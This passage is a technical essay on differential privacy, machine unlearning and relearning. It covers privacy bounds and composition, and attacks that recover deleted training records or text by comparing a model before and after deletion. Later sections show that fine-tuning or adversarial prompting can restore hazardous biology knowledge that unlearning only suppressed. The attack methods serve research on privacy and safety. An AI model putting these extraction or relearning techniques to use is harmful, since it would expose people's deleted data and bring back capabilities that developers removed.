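| Prior | Highest posterior, ε = 0.1 | Highest posterior, ε = 1 | Highest posterior, ε = 5 |
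|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 60% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 23% | 94% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 73% | 99.3% |

A publisher who uses differential privacy caps this ratio in advance for everyone, which the shop with the smudged receipt did not do. A worried patient can therefore calculate the highest posterior probability that any adversary they have in mind could reach.

Some critics consider a cap on the ratio the wrong measure, because people care more about the absolute chance of exposure. A rise from 0.1% to 0.27% may not worry anyone. Kazan and colleagues reply that differential privacy caps the absolute change too. The change is at most 24 percentage points when ε is 1 and 85 points when ε is 5, which would raise an adversary's confidence from about 8% to 92%. Some methods of adding noise cannot produce changes this large. Even so, an organisation that advertises differential privacy without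 publishing its ε has told people very little.

### Repeated releases

If a publisher makes two releases, with parameters ε₁ and ε₂, the first can multiply the adversary's odds by up to e^ε₁ and the second by up to e^ε₂. Together they therefore satisfy differential privacy with parameter ε₁ + ε₂. Ten releases at ε = 0.5 have the same guarantee as one at ε = 5, so the adversary who started at 1% could again reach 60%. This result, the basic composition theorem, holds even if the adversary chooses each question after seeing the previous answers.

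k-anonymity has no such rule, which is why two acceptable hospital tables could together reveal Alice's diagnosis. If both hospitals had used differential privacy, their parameters would have added up without any coordination between them. Somebody still has to keep count, though. Neither hospital would know the total unless it knew about the other's release, and no rule stops a third from publishing.

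Adding up the ε values of successive releases often gives a pessimistic limit. Kazan and colleagues consider an adversary with a 50% prior and a series of releases at ε = 0.05. Under basic composition, the upper limit on the posterior passes 80% after 28 releases. More refined theorems, which allow a small chance that the limit fails, raise this to 51 or 96 releases, but the guarantee still weakens with every release.

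Publishers can also make the total look smaller by their choice of what to protect. In another of Kazan and colleagues' examples, an organisation publishes daily statistics about a service with annual subscriptions, and its stated privacy parameter covers one user's data for one day. That figure is correct, but the same people use the service all year, and most would want to know the yearly figure. If an adversary starts out 50% sure that a given person subscribes, the published statistics can raise that to at most 83% after a week and 96% after a month.

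### The objection about correlated records

*No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*, a 2011 paper by Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, challenges the popular claim that differential privacy makes no assumptions about the data. It proves a theorem similar to Dwork's. If a release is precise enough to distinguish reliably between some possible databases, then for any yes-or-no secret, the data could have been generated in a way that lets an adversary who knows how it was generated go from even odds on the secret to near certainty. For instance, suppose Bob is ill exactly when an outbreak is large. A release that reliably shows whether the outbreak was large or small then also reveals whether Bob is ill to anyone who knows of this link.

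Correlations like this occur in ordinary data. Suppose a disease infects either all ten members of a household or none of them, and a hospital publishes the number of cases in the area with ε = 0.5. One record can change the adversary's odds by a factor of at most 1.65. But the household adds either ten cases or none, and for ten records the limit is e^5, or about 148. An adversary who gave the household a 1% chance of infection could raise that estimate to 60% for every member. Dwork and Naor had already stated this rule for groups, and they expected protection to weaken as groups grew because the database is meant to reveal facts about large groups.

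Kifer and Machanavajjhala argued that a privacy definition should hide all evidence that a person took part. In one of their examples, Bob joins a social network and introduces Alice and Charlie, who then connect. Deleting Bob's record and his connections leaves the link between Alice and Charlie, which would not exist without him.

Later researchers turned the objection into an attack. In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, Mittal and his colleagues used friendships between users of Gowalla, a location-sharing social network, to infer a person's location from differentially private answers. Their remedy adds more noise where records are more closely related, but it assumes that the data's owner knows exactly how strong the relationships are.

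In *Pufferfish* (2014), Kifer and Machanavajjhala proposed a framework in which the publisher must write its assumptions down. The publisher specifies the possible secrets, the pairs of secrets that an adversary must not be able to tell apart, and a set of probability distributions for the data. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) describes each distribution as a belief that an adversary may hold. For every belief θ in the set, every pair of secrets s₁ and s₂ that are possible under it, and every output w, the method M must satisfy

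Pr[M(data) = w | s₁, θ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(data) = w | s₂, θ]

In the household example, the set could include the belief that all ten people are infected or none are. The publisher would then need about ten times as much noise to keep the same ε. If the set contains only beliefs in which people's records are independent, and every fact about a person's record counts as a secret, the condition is equivalent to differential privacy. *Interpreting Network Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the framework to specify which facts about a network a release protects, and under what assumptions. Glukhov and colleagues take the same approach in their guarantee for language models, which they call information censorship.

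Pufferfish also has a serious weakness. According to *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026), a method can satisfy the definition and leak nothing when run once, yet reveal the entire dataset when run again. The paper derives the extra conditions a method must meet for its privacy parameters to add up safely across runs, and these closely resemble differential privacy. A publisher who wants to protect correlated records over many releases therefore needs something like both Pufferfish and differential privacy.

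McSherry rejected the charge that differential privacy assumes independent records, replying in the comments on Mittal's post that the guarantee holds for any data, even when records are correlated. In his view, it protects the data a person contributes and was never meant to protect every fact about them. If your sister gives her genome to a database, her genome will reveal something about yours, and McSherry doubts that you are entitled to stop her.

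Tschantz and colleagues make this reply precise by distinguishing causation from correlation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. If Ada's genes had been different, Byron's might have been too, and both their answers could have changed the result. Differential privacy with parameter ε guarantees a limit of e^ε on the effect of changing Ada's answer alone, whatever her genes are and however closely she and Byron are related, but it doesn't guarantee that limit for the combined effect.

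I think this reply is mathematically correct, but Mittal is right that it may not reassure the people in the data. Differential privacy limits what a person's own answer would add, which is what they need to know when deciding whether to join a survey. But judging whether the survey should take place at all requires knowing what its results will reveal, and the publisher can't determine that without making assumptions about the adversary.

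### Could the same guarantee cover dangerous knowledge?

Differential privacy requires a defined unit of protection, usually one person's record. The change in outputs when that unit changes must be measurable, and the added randomness must be enough to hide it.

Dangerous knowledge is the clearest example of information that lacks the unit differential privacy needs. A method for making a toxin may appear in parts across hundreds of papers and textbooks, so removing any one of them changes little. A developer could treat each document as a unit and train a model with differential privacy, but the model could still learn whatever many documents have in common. For a thousand documents and an ε of 0.1 for each, the bound on their combined effect is a factor of e^100, which is too large to be useful in practice.

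Tschantz and colleagues describe a similar case, a neural network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. Training it with differential privacy would have ensured that each person's photograph made little difference to the network, but anyone could still use it to predict a stranger's orientation. The harm comes from a general pattern, which differential privacy is designed to let researchers learn.

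Changes in outputs are easier to measure. Evaluators can compare how likely a model is to answer correctly when trained with and without a given body of text, or use Glukhov and colleagues' measure of the adversary's confidence. The results apply only to the questions and adversaries tested, whereas the definition of differential privacy covers every possible output.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but this randomness is not calibrated to hide any particular piece of knowledge. Adding enough randomness to hide it would also make the answers unreliable for legitimate users. A chemist cannot use a procedure with random errors in its quantities the way a health department can use a case count that is wrong by ten.

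## Does deleting training data protect it from someone who saw the earlier model?

Personal data are easier to protect than dangerous knowledge in one respect, because one person's record is a well-defined unit. European and Californian law lets people ask a company to delete their data. But a model already trained on the data may still reproduce them, so deleting the company's files may not be enough. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) quotes draft guidance from 2020 in which the UK's data protection regulator warned that a company might have to retrain the model or delete it. Retraining a large model after every request is expensive, so researchers developed machine unlearning to get the same result more cheaply.

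### Exact and approximate unlearning

Let D be the training data, A the training method and x the record to delete. An unlearning method R takes the data, the trained model A(D) and the record, and produces a new model. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, call the method exact if, for every dataset and every record in it,

R(D, A(D), x) has the same probability distribution as A(D without x)

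Training is partly random, so two runs on the same data give different models. The definition therefore requires each possible model to be as likely after unlearning as after retraining.

Retraining from scratch meets this definition. A method called SISA requires less computation. It splits the training data at random into parts, or shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. To delete a record, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

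Approximate unlearning allows the unlearned model to differ somewhat from one retrained without the deleted data. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) describes a formal version in which the method must satisfy the inequality from (ε, δ)-differential privacy, applied to the unlearned and retrained models instead of to outputs from two datasets. Many methods for language models come with no such guarantee. Gradient ascent, for example, runs training in reverse on the forget set to make the model less likely to produce it, and the developer then tests how well this worked. Cianfarani and Cohen consider current unlearning methods not yet suitable for large-scale use.

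Both definitions compare the new model with a retrained one. Neither limits what an adversary who kept the old model can learn by comparing it with the new one.

### Subtracting one release from another

Suppose a firm publishes the average salary of five employees, which is 50,000. One of them asks the firm to delete her data, and it publishes a new average for the other four, 47,500. This is exact unlearning, because the firm would have published the same figure if it had never held her salary. But anyone who saw both averages can work it out:

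5 × 50,000 − 4 × 47,500 = 250,000 − 190,000 = 60,000

Neither average gives her salary by itself, so the attack compares the two. In *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) point out that this differencing attack defeats every definition of unlearning that perfect retraining satisfies. Retraining removes her record's influence only from the second release, so the difference between the two releases is due to her record.

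The same subtraction works on simple machine learning models. Linear regression predicts a quantity such as income from a weighted sum of a person's attributes, and the weights are the model. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, show that when a developer deletes one record and retrains,

C × (old weights − new weights) = some number × the deleted record

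Here the record is a list of attribute values, and C is a matrix that summarises how the attributes vary together in the training data. The attacker doesn't have C but can estimate it from public data about similar people. These models also usually include a constant attribute that equals 1 for everyone, so the attacker can remove the unknown number by rescaling the result until that entry is 1.

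Bertran and colleagues tested the attack on income data from a US census survey in three states. They fully retrained the model after each deletion and still recovered the deleted records almost perfectly. An approximate version also produced close copies of images deleted from the training data of simple image classifiers.

The researchers also tried membership inference, which tests whether a particular record was in the training data, on a single linear model. A leading method did little better than guessing. The people whose data were in these models therefore faced little risk from membership inference, but a deletion request could expose the deleted record to the reconstruction attack. That attack does require the weights of both models, and in the tests the two versions differed by only one record.

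### Extracting deleted text

Language models have no equation this simple, but an attacker can still compare their predictions. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has the models from before and after exact unlearning and the first half of each deleted text. The attacker tries to reproduce the second half word for word.

A language model writes by repeatedly assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Training on a text raises the probabilities of the tokens that follow one another in it. If the old model thinks a token much likelier than the new one does, the deleted text is a probable reason. Wu and colleagues exaggerate this difference:

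log score = log(new probability) + w × [log(old probability) − log(new probability)]

When w is 1, the result is the old model's prediction, and larger values move it further away from the new model's prediction. Suppose the old model gives "flu" a probability of 40% and "asthma" 30%, while the new model gives them 50% and 10%. Both models rate "flu" as more likely. With w at 2, the score is the old probability squared, divided by the new one, or 0.32 for "flu" and 0.90 for "asthma". The attack therefore selects "asthma". To avoid gibberish, it excludes tokens that have an extremely low probability under the old model.

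The researchers used Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, and Meta's larger Llama2-7B. They fine-tuned each model on a collection of texts, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original on the same collection minus a randomly chosen 10%, called the forget set. The table gives the share of deleted texts whose second half the attacker recovered exactly.

| Texts | Model | New model only | Old model only | Both models |
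|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news articles (the MUSE benchmark) | Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
| BBC news articles (the MUSE benchmark) | Llama2-7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| Invented author biographies (the TOFU benchmark) | Phi-1.5 | 0.5% | 7.0% | 12.0% |
| Invented author biographies (the TOFU benchmark) | Llama2-7B | 1.0% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| General biology papers supplied with WMDP | Phi-1.5 | 0.9% | 6.9% | 19.2% |
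| General biology papers supplied with WMDP | Llama2-7B | 0.6% | 5.0% | 7.5% |

Unlearning worked well against someone who has only the new model. For Phi-1.5 on the news articles, having both models more than doubled the recovery rate of the old model alone. For Llama2-7B, the rate rose only from 38.4% to 43.8%. A further test simulated an attacker who knows details such as a patient's name, date of birth and visit date. The researchers deleted 100 of 1,000 synthetic medical records, and the rate rose from 14% to 21%.

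The set-up favours the attacker in several ways. It assumes the attacker already knows half of a text, which is a lot. The models were fine-tuned on each text two or three times in the main tests, whereas a text in the much larger initial training data might leave a fainter trace. The researchers set w to 2.0 for Phi-1.5 and 1.4 for Llama2-7B, values that did well when they compared the output with the deleted text, which a real attacker could not do. If the developer keeps the weights private, the attacker must also have saved the old model's probabilities for the right passages before the deletion.

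### Which records were deleted, and which remain?

An attacker may be able to learn which records were deleted without extracting their contents. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (Fu, Naderloui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses both versions of a model to sort records into three groups: forgotten, retained and never seen. The attacker can only send images to a classifier and read the probabilities it returns. The probability of the correct label tends to drop after unlearning for a forgotten image, stay high for a retained one and be lower in both versions for an unseen one. To find the boundaries between the groups, the attacker trains a similar model on other data, then makes a second version with some of that data deleted.

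When the developer unlearned by retraining, the attack sorted 92.5% of images correctly on one standard dataset, 80.0% on another and 59.3% on a third. Guessing would get about 33%. The attack depends heavily on overfitting, where a model does much better on its training data than on new data. On a fourth dataset, the attack was right 53.4% of the time when both versions of the model were heavily overfitted, but only 37.5% when neither was.

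Deletion also affected people who had not asked for it. An older attack that uses one model at a time recognised about 72% of the retained images in the first dataset as training data before unlearning, and at least 83% afterwards. Fu and colleagues attribute the rise to the model fitting the remaining records more closely when it has fewer to fit. These percentages don't count unseen images that the older attack wrongly called training data, so part of the rise could come from more false alarms. The evidence for the three-way attack is better because its scores count those mistakes.

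Cohen and colleagues give a simpler example of harm to others. Suppose five salaries are 30,000, 40,000, 50,000, 60,000 and 90,000, and a firm publishes the median, 50,000. Alice, who earns 90,000, has her record deleted. If the firm uses the lower of the two middle values when the number of salaries is even, the new median is 40,000, which reveals another colleague's salary.

They also prove that this can happen on a much larger scale. For a task they constructed, a single release can satisfy strong differential privacy, yet an attacker who controls a few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting them one at a time and looking at each retrained result. The theorem shows that making deletion equivalent to retraining isn't enough to protect the people whose records remain, though it doesn't estimate how much ordinary models leak. Cohen and colleagues propose a definition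 under which deletions reveal nothing about the remaining records beyond what the first release and the deleted values already show. This definition still permits exact sums, so it would not have protected the deleted salary of 60,000.

### Does the old model already give the data away?

Some researchers regard comparisons with an earlier model as outside the scope of unlearning. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, exclude these comparisons because they rely on information published before the deletion request. Cohen and colleagues mention the related argument that people can accept this risk if they know about it. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) raises the practical objection that companies normally have to take the old model offline as soon as they update it, so attackers cannot compare the two. This objection applies to attackers who arrive after the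 deletion, but not to those who saved the old model's answers or downloaded its weights.

A more serious objection is that anyone with the old model already has most of the information. In Wu and colleagues' results for Llama2-7B on the news articles, the old model alone accounts for 38.4 of the 43.8 percentage points. They also found that the advantage of having both models shrank as they trained Phi-1.5 for longer and it memorised more of the text. When a model has memorised a passage thoroughly, an attacker can get it from the old version alone, so deletion makes little difference.

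The objection fails when the old model reveals little by itself. An attack on Phi-1.5 alone extracted fewer than half as many news articles as an attack that also used its successor. Bertran and colleagues' linear models are the clearest counterexample, since membership inference on one version was close to guessing, while an attacker with two versions could reconstruct nearly the whole record. An attacker also has to compare the versions to learn who asked for deletion, and that information may itself be sensitive.

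### Information that unlearning leaves behind

These attacks work even if unlearning is perfect. If it is imperfect, the new model may also leak information without the earlier model. Hsu and colleagues made changes too small for a person to notice to images that a model was supposed to have forgotten. In one test, over 7% of the forgotten images had altered versions that the unlearned model still classified correctly but a retrained model did not. Further training on related material can also bring back knowledge that an unlearned language model seemed to have lost.

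Chourasia and Shah identify another leftover, the partial results that some methods store from earlier training to make later deletions faster. These can carry information about deleted records into later models. They construct a method that meets a standard definition of unlearning at every release but reveals the deleted record to someone who sees enough releases.

More thorough unlearning leaves fewer traces of the deleted data in the new model, but it can make the difference between the old and new models more informative. On the invented biographies, Wu and colleagues recovered 12.0% of the texts after exact unlearning and between 7.3% and 9.0% after approximate unlearning, compared with 7.0% from the old model alone. Most of the approximate methods leaked less because they had damaged the model's performance on the texts it was meant to keep, not because their design was safer. That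 damage made comparing the two models less useful to the attacker. A test of the new model alone can therefore give exact unlearning the best possible result and miss the leak that exact unlearning makes worse.

### Requests that depend on the published model

People may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of Alice, who tries a new language model and sees no need to request deletion. A few weeks and several updates later, the model starts repeating her personal information, so she makes a request. Her request is adaptive, meaning it depends on models the developer has already published. Many guarantees assume that deletion requests don't depend on earlier models.

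Gupta and colleagues show how such a guarantee can fail, using SISA with three shards. Suppose the training data contain two copies of each example, and each shard's model is a lookup table containing only the examples in its own shard. The majority vote is right when the two copies landed in different shards, which happens about two-thirds of the time. Then suppose people delete exactly the examples that the vote classifies correctly. Both copies of every remaining example are in the same shard, so only one of the three models contains it, and accuracy on the remaining data is zero. Retraining from scratch would shuffle the copies again and restore accuracy to about two-thirds, so SISA's result is no longer equivalent to retraining.

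The requests caused this failure by revealing how the method had randomly divided the data. Gupta and colleagues found a weaker form of the effect in neural networks trained on three image datasets. They guessed each image's shard by checking which model was most confident about it, then deleted the images they had assigned to half of the shards. They could then detect that the result differed from full retraining.

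Even full retraining can leak deleted data when people choose their deletion requests based on earlier published results. In an example from Chourasia and Shah, a database contains −2, 2 and one private number, either −1 or 1, and its owner publishes the sum. If the sum is negative, everyone with a negative number asks for deletion; otherwise everyone with a positive number does. The new sum is 2 if the private number was −1 and −2 if it was 1, so publishing it reveals the deleted number.

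| Private number | First sum | Numbers deleted | Sum after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −2 and −1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | −2 |

Someone who sees only the second sum can still work out the private number that its owner deleted. They do this using side information about how people react to a release. A real attacker might know that members of a group tend to leave together after a model exposes one of them. Cianfarani and Cohen report that definitions that ignore adaptive requests are still popular.

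### Noise and other defences

The simplest defence is to process deletion requests in batches. If two employees had left before the firm published its second average, subtraction would have given only the sum of their salaries. Batching helps less with language models. Wu and colleagues found that the amount of data deleted made little difference to how much they could extract. They also tried hiding the change by adding unrelated texts when they retrained Phi-1.5. Even when they added ten times as much text as they had deleted, recovery fell only slightly.

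Differential privacy can limit what someone learns about a deleted record by comparing the two models. If a developer trains the first model with privacy parameter ε and later retrains without Alice's record, only the first model depends on her data. Someone with both versions can then learn no more about her record than ε allows for the first, as long as the deletion requests don't depend on that model. The remaining records are used to train both models, so for them the two privacy parameters add up. Chourasia and Shah prove that when deletion requests depend on earlier models, the remaining records also need some protection, because the requests can otherwise carry information about deleted records. They propose adding random noise to each training update, which limits what the model reveals about current records and gradually erases information about deleted ones.

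Defences against someone who saw the earlier model lower accuracy. Fu and colleagues tested several on a small image classifier, including dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting.

| Defence | Records the attack sorted correctly | Classifier's accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 68.0% |
| Giving only the predicted label | 53.3% | 68.0% |
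| Dropout | 43.9% | 63.2% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 5 | 34.6% | 49.8% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Differential privacy reduced the attack's success almost to the level of guessing, but the classifier lost about a quarter of its accuracy. Fu and colleagues prefer dropout as a compromise, although it doesn't guarantee protection against a better attack. Wu and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they added noise to language model training. Enough noise reduced recovery to roughly the level of the old model alone, but left the model barely better on the retained texts than before fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues had more success against adaptive requests, since modest noise defeated their own attack on SISA. That noise was far too small for their theorem to apply, so it might not stop a different attack.

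A developer who uses differential privacy with a small enough ε would hardly need unlearning. Cohen and colleagues describe a definition that lets the developer publish one differentially private result and ignore every deletion request, because the result would have been almost the same without the data of the people who asked. But ε has to be small enough to cover all of those people together, since the protection weakens as the group grows.

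## Can related material bring back a capability removed from a model?

Developers tend to try to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology by altering the trained model until it stops answering questions on the subject, because there is no single record to delete. If the knowledge is still in the weights, an adversary with some related text may be able to bring it back.

### Removal and suppression

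Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which eliminates the influence of chosen training data on a model's weights, from suppression, which makes certain outputs less likely. Removal means retraining without the data, or exact unlearning. It works only on data that someone can find in the training set, so it can't target a general ability such as knowing how to synthesise a toxic molecule. Most unlearning methods for generative AI are forms of suppression.

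Removing information from a model and stopping the model from producing it are separate goals, and achieving one does not guarantee the other. A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it, while a model retrained without a certain phone number may still produce that number because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also describe a model retrained without one patient's records. If a user supplies some facts about her, the model may infer her health from what it learned about similar patients.

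Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal more precisely. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, the training data would have been different, and so would the trained weights. After complete removal, the weights should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. If Y is the correct answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, removal is complete when

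I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here, I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge. Deeb and Roger estimate the mutual information indirectly, by attacking the model and checking which answers it recovers.

### How the methods work

Gradient ascent, or training in reverse, tends to damage the rest of the model too. Gradient difference tries to prevent this by adding a second term:

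loss = −(loss on the forget set) + α × (loss on the retain set)

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the total. The retain set is a sample of what the model should still know, and α controls how much it counts. The first term has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the total by making the model worse on the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces that term with one that avoids this collapse.

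Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) together with WMDP. RMU changes the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Training pushes the activations for hazardous text at a chosen layer towards a fixed random direction, while a second term in the training loss keeps the activations for ordinary text close to their original values. The later layers then receive little usable information when the model is asked a hazardous question.

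Circuit breaking is a similar method, designed mainly to defend against jailbreaks. It trains the model so that the activations that occur while it produces harmful text point in a direction unrelated to their original one, which makes a harmful answer break down partway through. This is suppression, since the aim is to interrupt an output. Several of the relearning studies described below tested RMU, but none tested circuit breaking.

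### Names that come back

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studies an adversary who can fine-tune an unlearned model, either directly, because the weights are open, or through a fine-tuning service. The adversary has only some related text that doesn't contain the answers, without the original model or the whole forget set.

In the first test, the researchers used gradient ascent to make a Phi-1.5 model unlearn ten of the fictional authors whose biographies it had learned. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about those ten authors that left out one book by each. Before unlearning, the model could name *Le Petit Sultan* as a book by one of them. After unlearning, it made up the title "Tensor Law" instead. After fine-tuning on material that mentioned another book by that author but not *Le Petit Sultan*, it gave the correct title again.

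The second test used a Llama-2-7b model fine-tuned on the Harry Potter novels and on discussions of them. To make the model unlearn this material, the researchers trained it on alternative versions of the same text. They then fine-tuned it on excerpts from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the model answered "Emily" after unlearning and "Hermione Granger" after the fine-tuning on excerpts.

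In both tests, the attack recovered the missing names more than 70% of the time when the developer had stopped unlearning early. It succeeded less often when the developer had continued unlearning for longer. More relearning did not always help the attacker. In the test with invented authors, the success rate fell after about 40 relearning steps.

For WMDP, the relearning text was general information from public articles, with no direct answers to the test questions. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10. With gradient ascent, the average score was 1.27 after unlearning and 6.2 after relearning, close to the original model's score. RMU held up better in one respect, since the researchers could not get the model to complete sentences on the subject after relearning, although relearning did restore its multiple-choice answers.

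A smaller experiment suggests why related text works. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then unlearned the lists. They then fine-tuned it on the parts of the lists up to "Anthony", leaving out the "Mark" that followed. When the original lists had contained the pair seven times, the model produced it again in 100% of tests. The rate was 97% with five repetitions, 23% with three, and zero with one. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had not broken the link between them, so making "Anthony" likely again also made "Mark" likely.

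### Was the knowledge still there, or did the attack teach it?

The relearning text did not mention Hermione, so when the model produced her name again, the name probably came from its weights rather than from the text. But the text might contain enough clues for any capable model to guess the answer. A sound test therefore needs a control model that never learned the material and gets the same fine-tuning. If the control improves as much as the unlearned model, the answer came from the text.

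Invented authors suit this test because no model can have learned about them from other data. Hu and colleagues also checked that the missing titles and names could not be inferred from the relearning text alone. The WMDP result is harder to interpret, because a model that retains a lot of ordinary biology might infer some answers from a general article. Hu and colleagues did not have the ideal control, a model trained without the hazardous material.

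A second control uses unrelated text to test whether the attacker needs side information at all. In the experiment with first names, fine-tuning on text that ended in "Anthony" restored the pair every time. Fine-tuning on a list of women's names restored it in 20% of cases, and on gibberish in 9%. Some of the effect came from fine-tuning of any kind, but most depended on relevant text.

Deeb and Roger designed their test so that the attacker can train for longer without teaching the answers. They collected facts that give no clues to one another, such as the years of events in the twentieth century, and divided them into five groups of 157. After unlearning all five, they fine-tuned the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Their measure of success was

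recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

The tests on Llama 3 8B used gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. For facts the model had learned in its initial training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This overstates the share of knowledge recovered, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, a model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of about 42%. Even so, 88% is far above what guessing could explain.

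The attack worked less well on invented birthdays that the researchers had added to the model by fine-tuning. Tests that use such facts may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is. Hu and colleagues' tests with authors and Harry Potter also used material added by fine-tuning, so knowledge from initial training may be easier to bring back than their results suggest.

### Tests of current methods in 2026

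Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to fine-tune the model. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) applied four unlearning methods to a small Llama model that had learned about fictional authors. A second language model then wrote questions in eight styles, such as role-play and false claims of authority, and revised those that failed.

| Method | Similarity to a retrained model on ordinary questions (maximum 1) | Attack success |
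|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

SimNPO scored almost perfectly on the standard measure, yet the attacks succeeded nearly as often as on the original model. The true gap between these results may be smaller, because an automated judge decided which attacks succeeded, and its verdicts matched a human's on only seven of ten answers. In two of its three mistakes, it counted an invented answer as a leak. Gupta and colleagues report no success rate for a model that had never learned about the two authors in the test, so it is unclear how many of the other successes were also false alarms. The test had only 40 questions.

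In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) studied image classifiers that were supposed to have forgotten one class of image. They compared each classifier's activations with those of ten models retrained without that class, on a scale where 1 means identical. Another retrained model scored 0.80 on images of the forgotten class. A classifier treated with a method called SCRUB scored 0.52, even though it never classified those images correctly and was 99% accurate on the others. Yong and colleagues also prove that two models can give identical outputs but have different internal representations.

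Fine-tuning on a few forgotten images restored the class faster in models with these mismatches than in retrained ones. This is better evidence that the old knowledge is still there than a low score is, because a badly damaged model also differs from a retrained one and can score low too. One method in the study scored 0.02, but its model had lost most of its accuracy on the images it was meant to keep.

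### Does deeper unlearning last?

Hu and colleagues' results suggest that a developer could run unlearning for longer, but this may make the model useless. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared nine unlearning methods on three recent open-weight models. Gradient ascent reduced the biology score on WMDP to about 25%, the score expected from random guessing, but it also reduced Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 82.4% to 28.1%.

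A model can score low without this damage and still regain the knowledge. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each usable model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, leaving out the life-science material. On Gemma 4, gradient difference had reduced the biology score from 78.9% to 28.6%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 77.4%. With RMU, fine-tuning raised the score from 29.2% to 60.8%. A user fine-tuning either model could therefore restore much of the knowledge without using biology text or intending to.

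### Copying the behaviour into a new model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) used it to show that a model's outputs reveal little about what it contains. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and a teacher on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the teacher until their outputs were almost the same. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model regained the language much faster than the teacher learned it. A student that started from random weights and copied the same teacher was about as slow as the teacher.

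Unlearning may last longer if the developer first suppresses the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary method, then trains a new model to copy the suppressed one. The new model learns the behaviour but not the knowledge still hidden in the suppressed one. In some of Lee and colleagues' tests, where the unwanted skill was Korean or multiplication and division, the new model relearned the skill almost as slowly as a model that had never had it.

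Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation:

new weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + α × β × random noise

When α is 0, the model is unchanged, and when α and β are both 1, the student starts from scratch. Larger values of α made relearning slower but required more computation. At its strongest, the method matched a model retrained on perfectly filtered data while using 60–80% as much computation.

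The results on WMDP were weaker. Lee and colleagues used a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and set α to only 0.25. Relearning became harder, but the model's MMLU score fell by almost five points on average. Other methods offered a similar tradeoff. The researchers suspect that they distilled on too little text, about 0.015% of the amount used in the model's initial training. A large developer could distill on much more, but these results don't show how well that would work.

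Two later papers also use distillation. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model that handles images and text on 20% of the forgotten material raised its accuracy only from 29.3% to 30.6%. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to copy the refusals of another model that has been instructed not to discuss a topic. The trained model kept refusing when a user told it to ignore earlier instructions, but that is a much weaker attack than fine-tuning, and copying refusals is closer to suppressing a capability than to removing it.

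### Keeping the knowledge in a removable part

A developer can control where a model stores what it learns by deciding in advance which parts of the network each kind of text can update, as *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed. The developer can then delete the part that learned from dangerous text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a version of this question on a small model trained on Wikipedia. Text labelled as biology could update only a small set of reserved weights, which they set to zero after training. They then fine-tuned the model on a mixture that was half biology and counted the steps it needed to predict biology text as well as an ordinary model did. The model needed 350 steps, the same as a model trained without text on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science. A model treated with RMU,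 an unlearning method, needed only 50.

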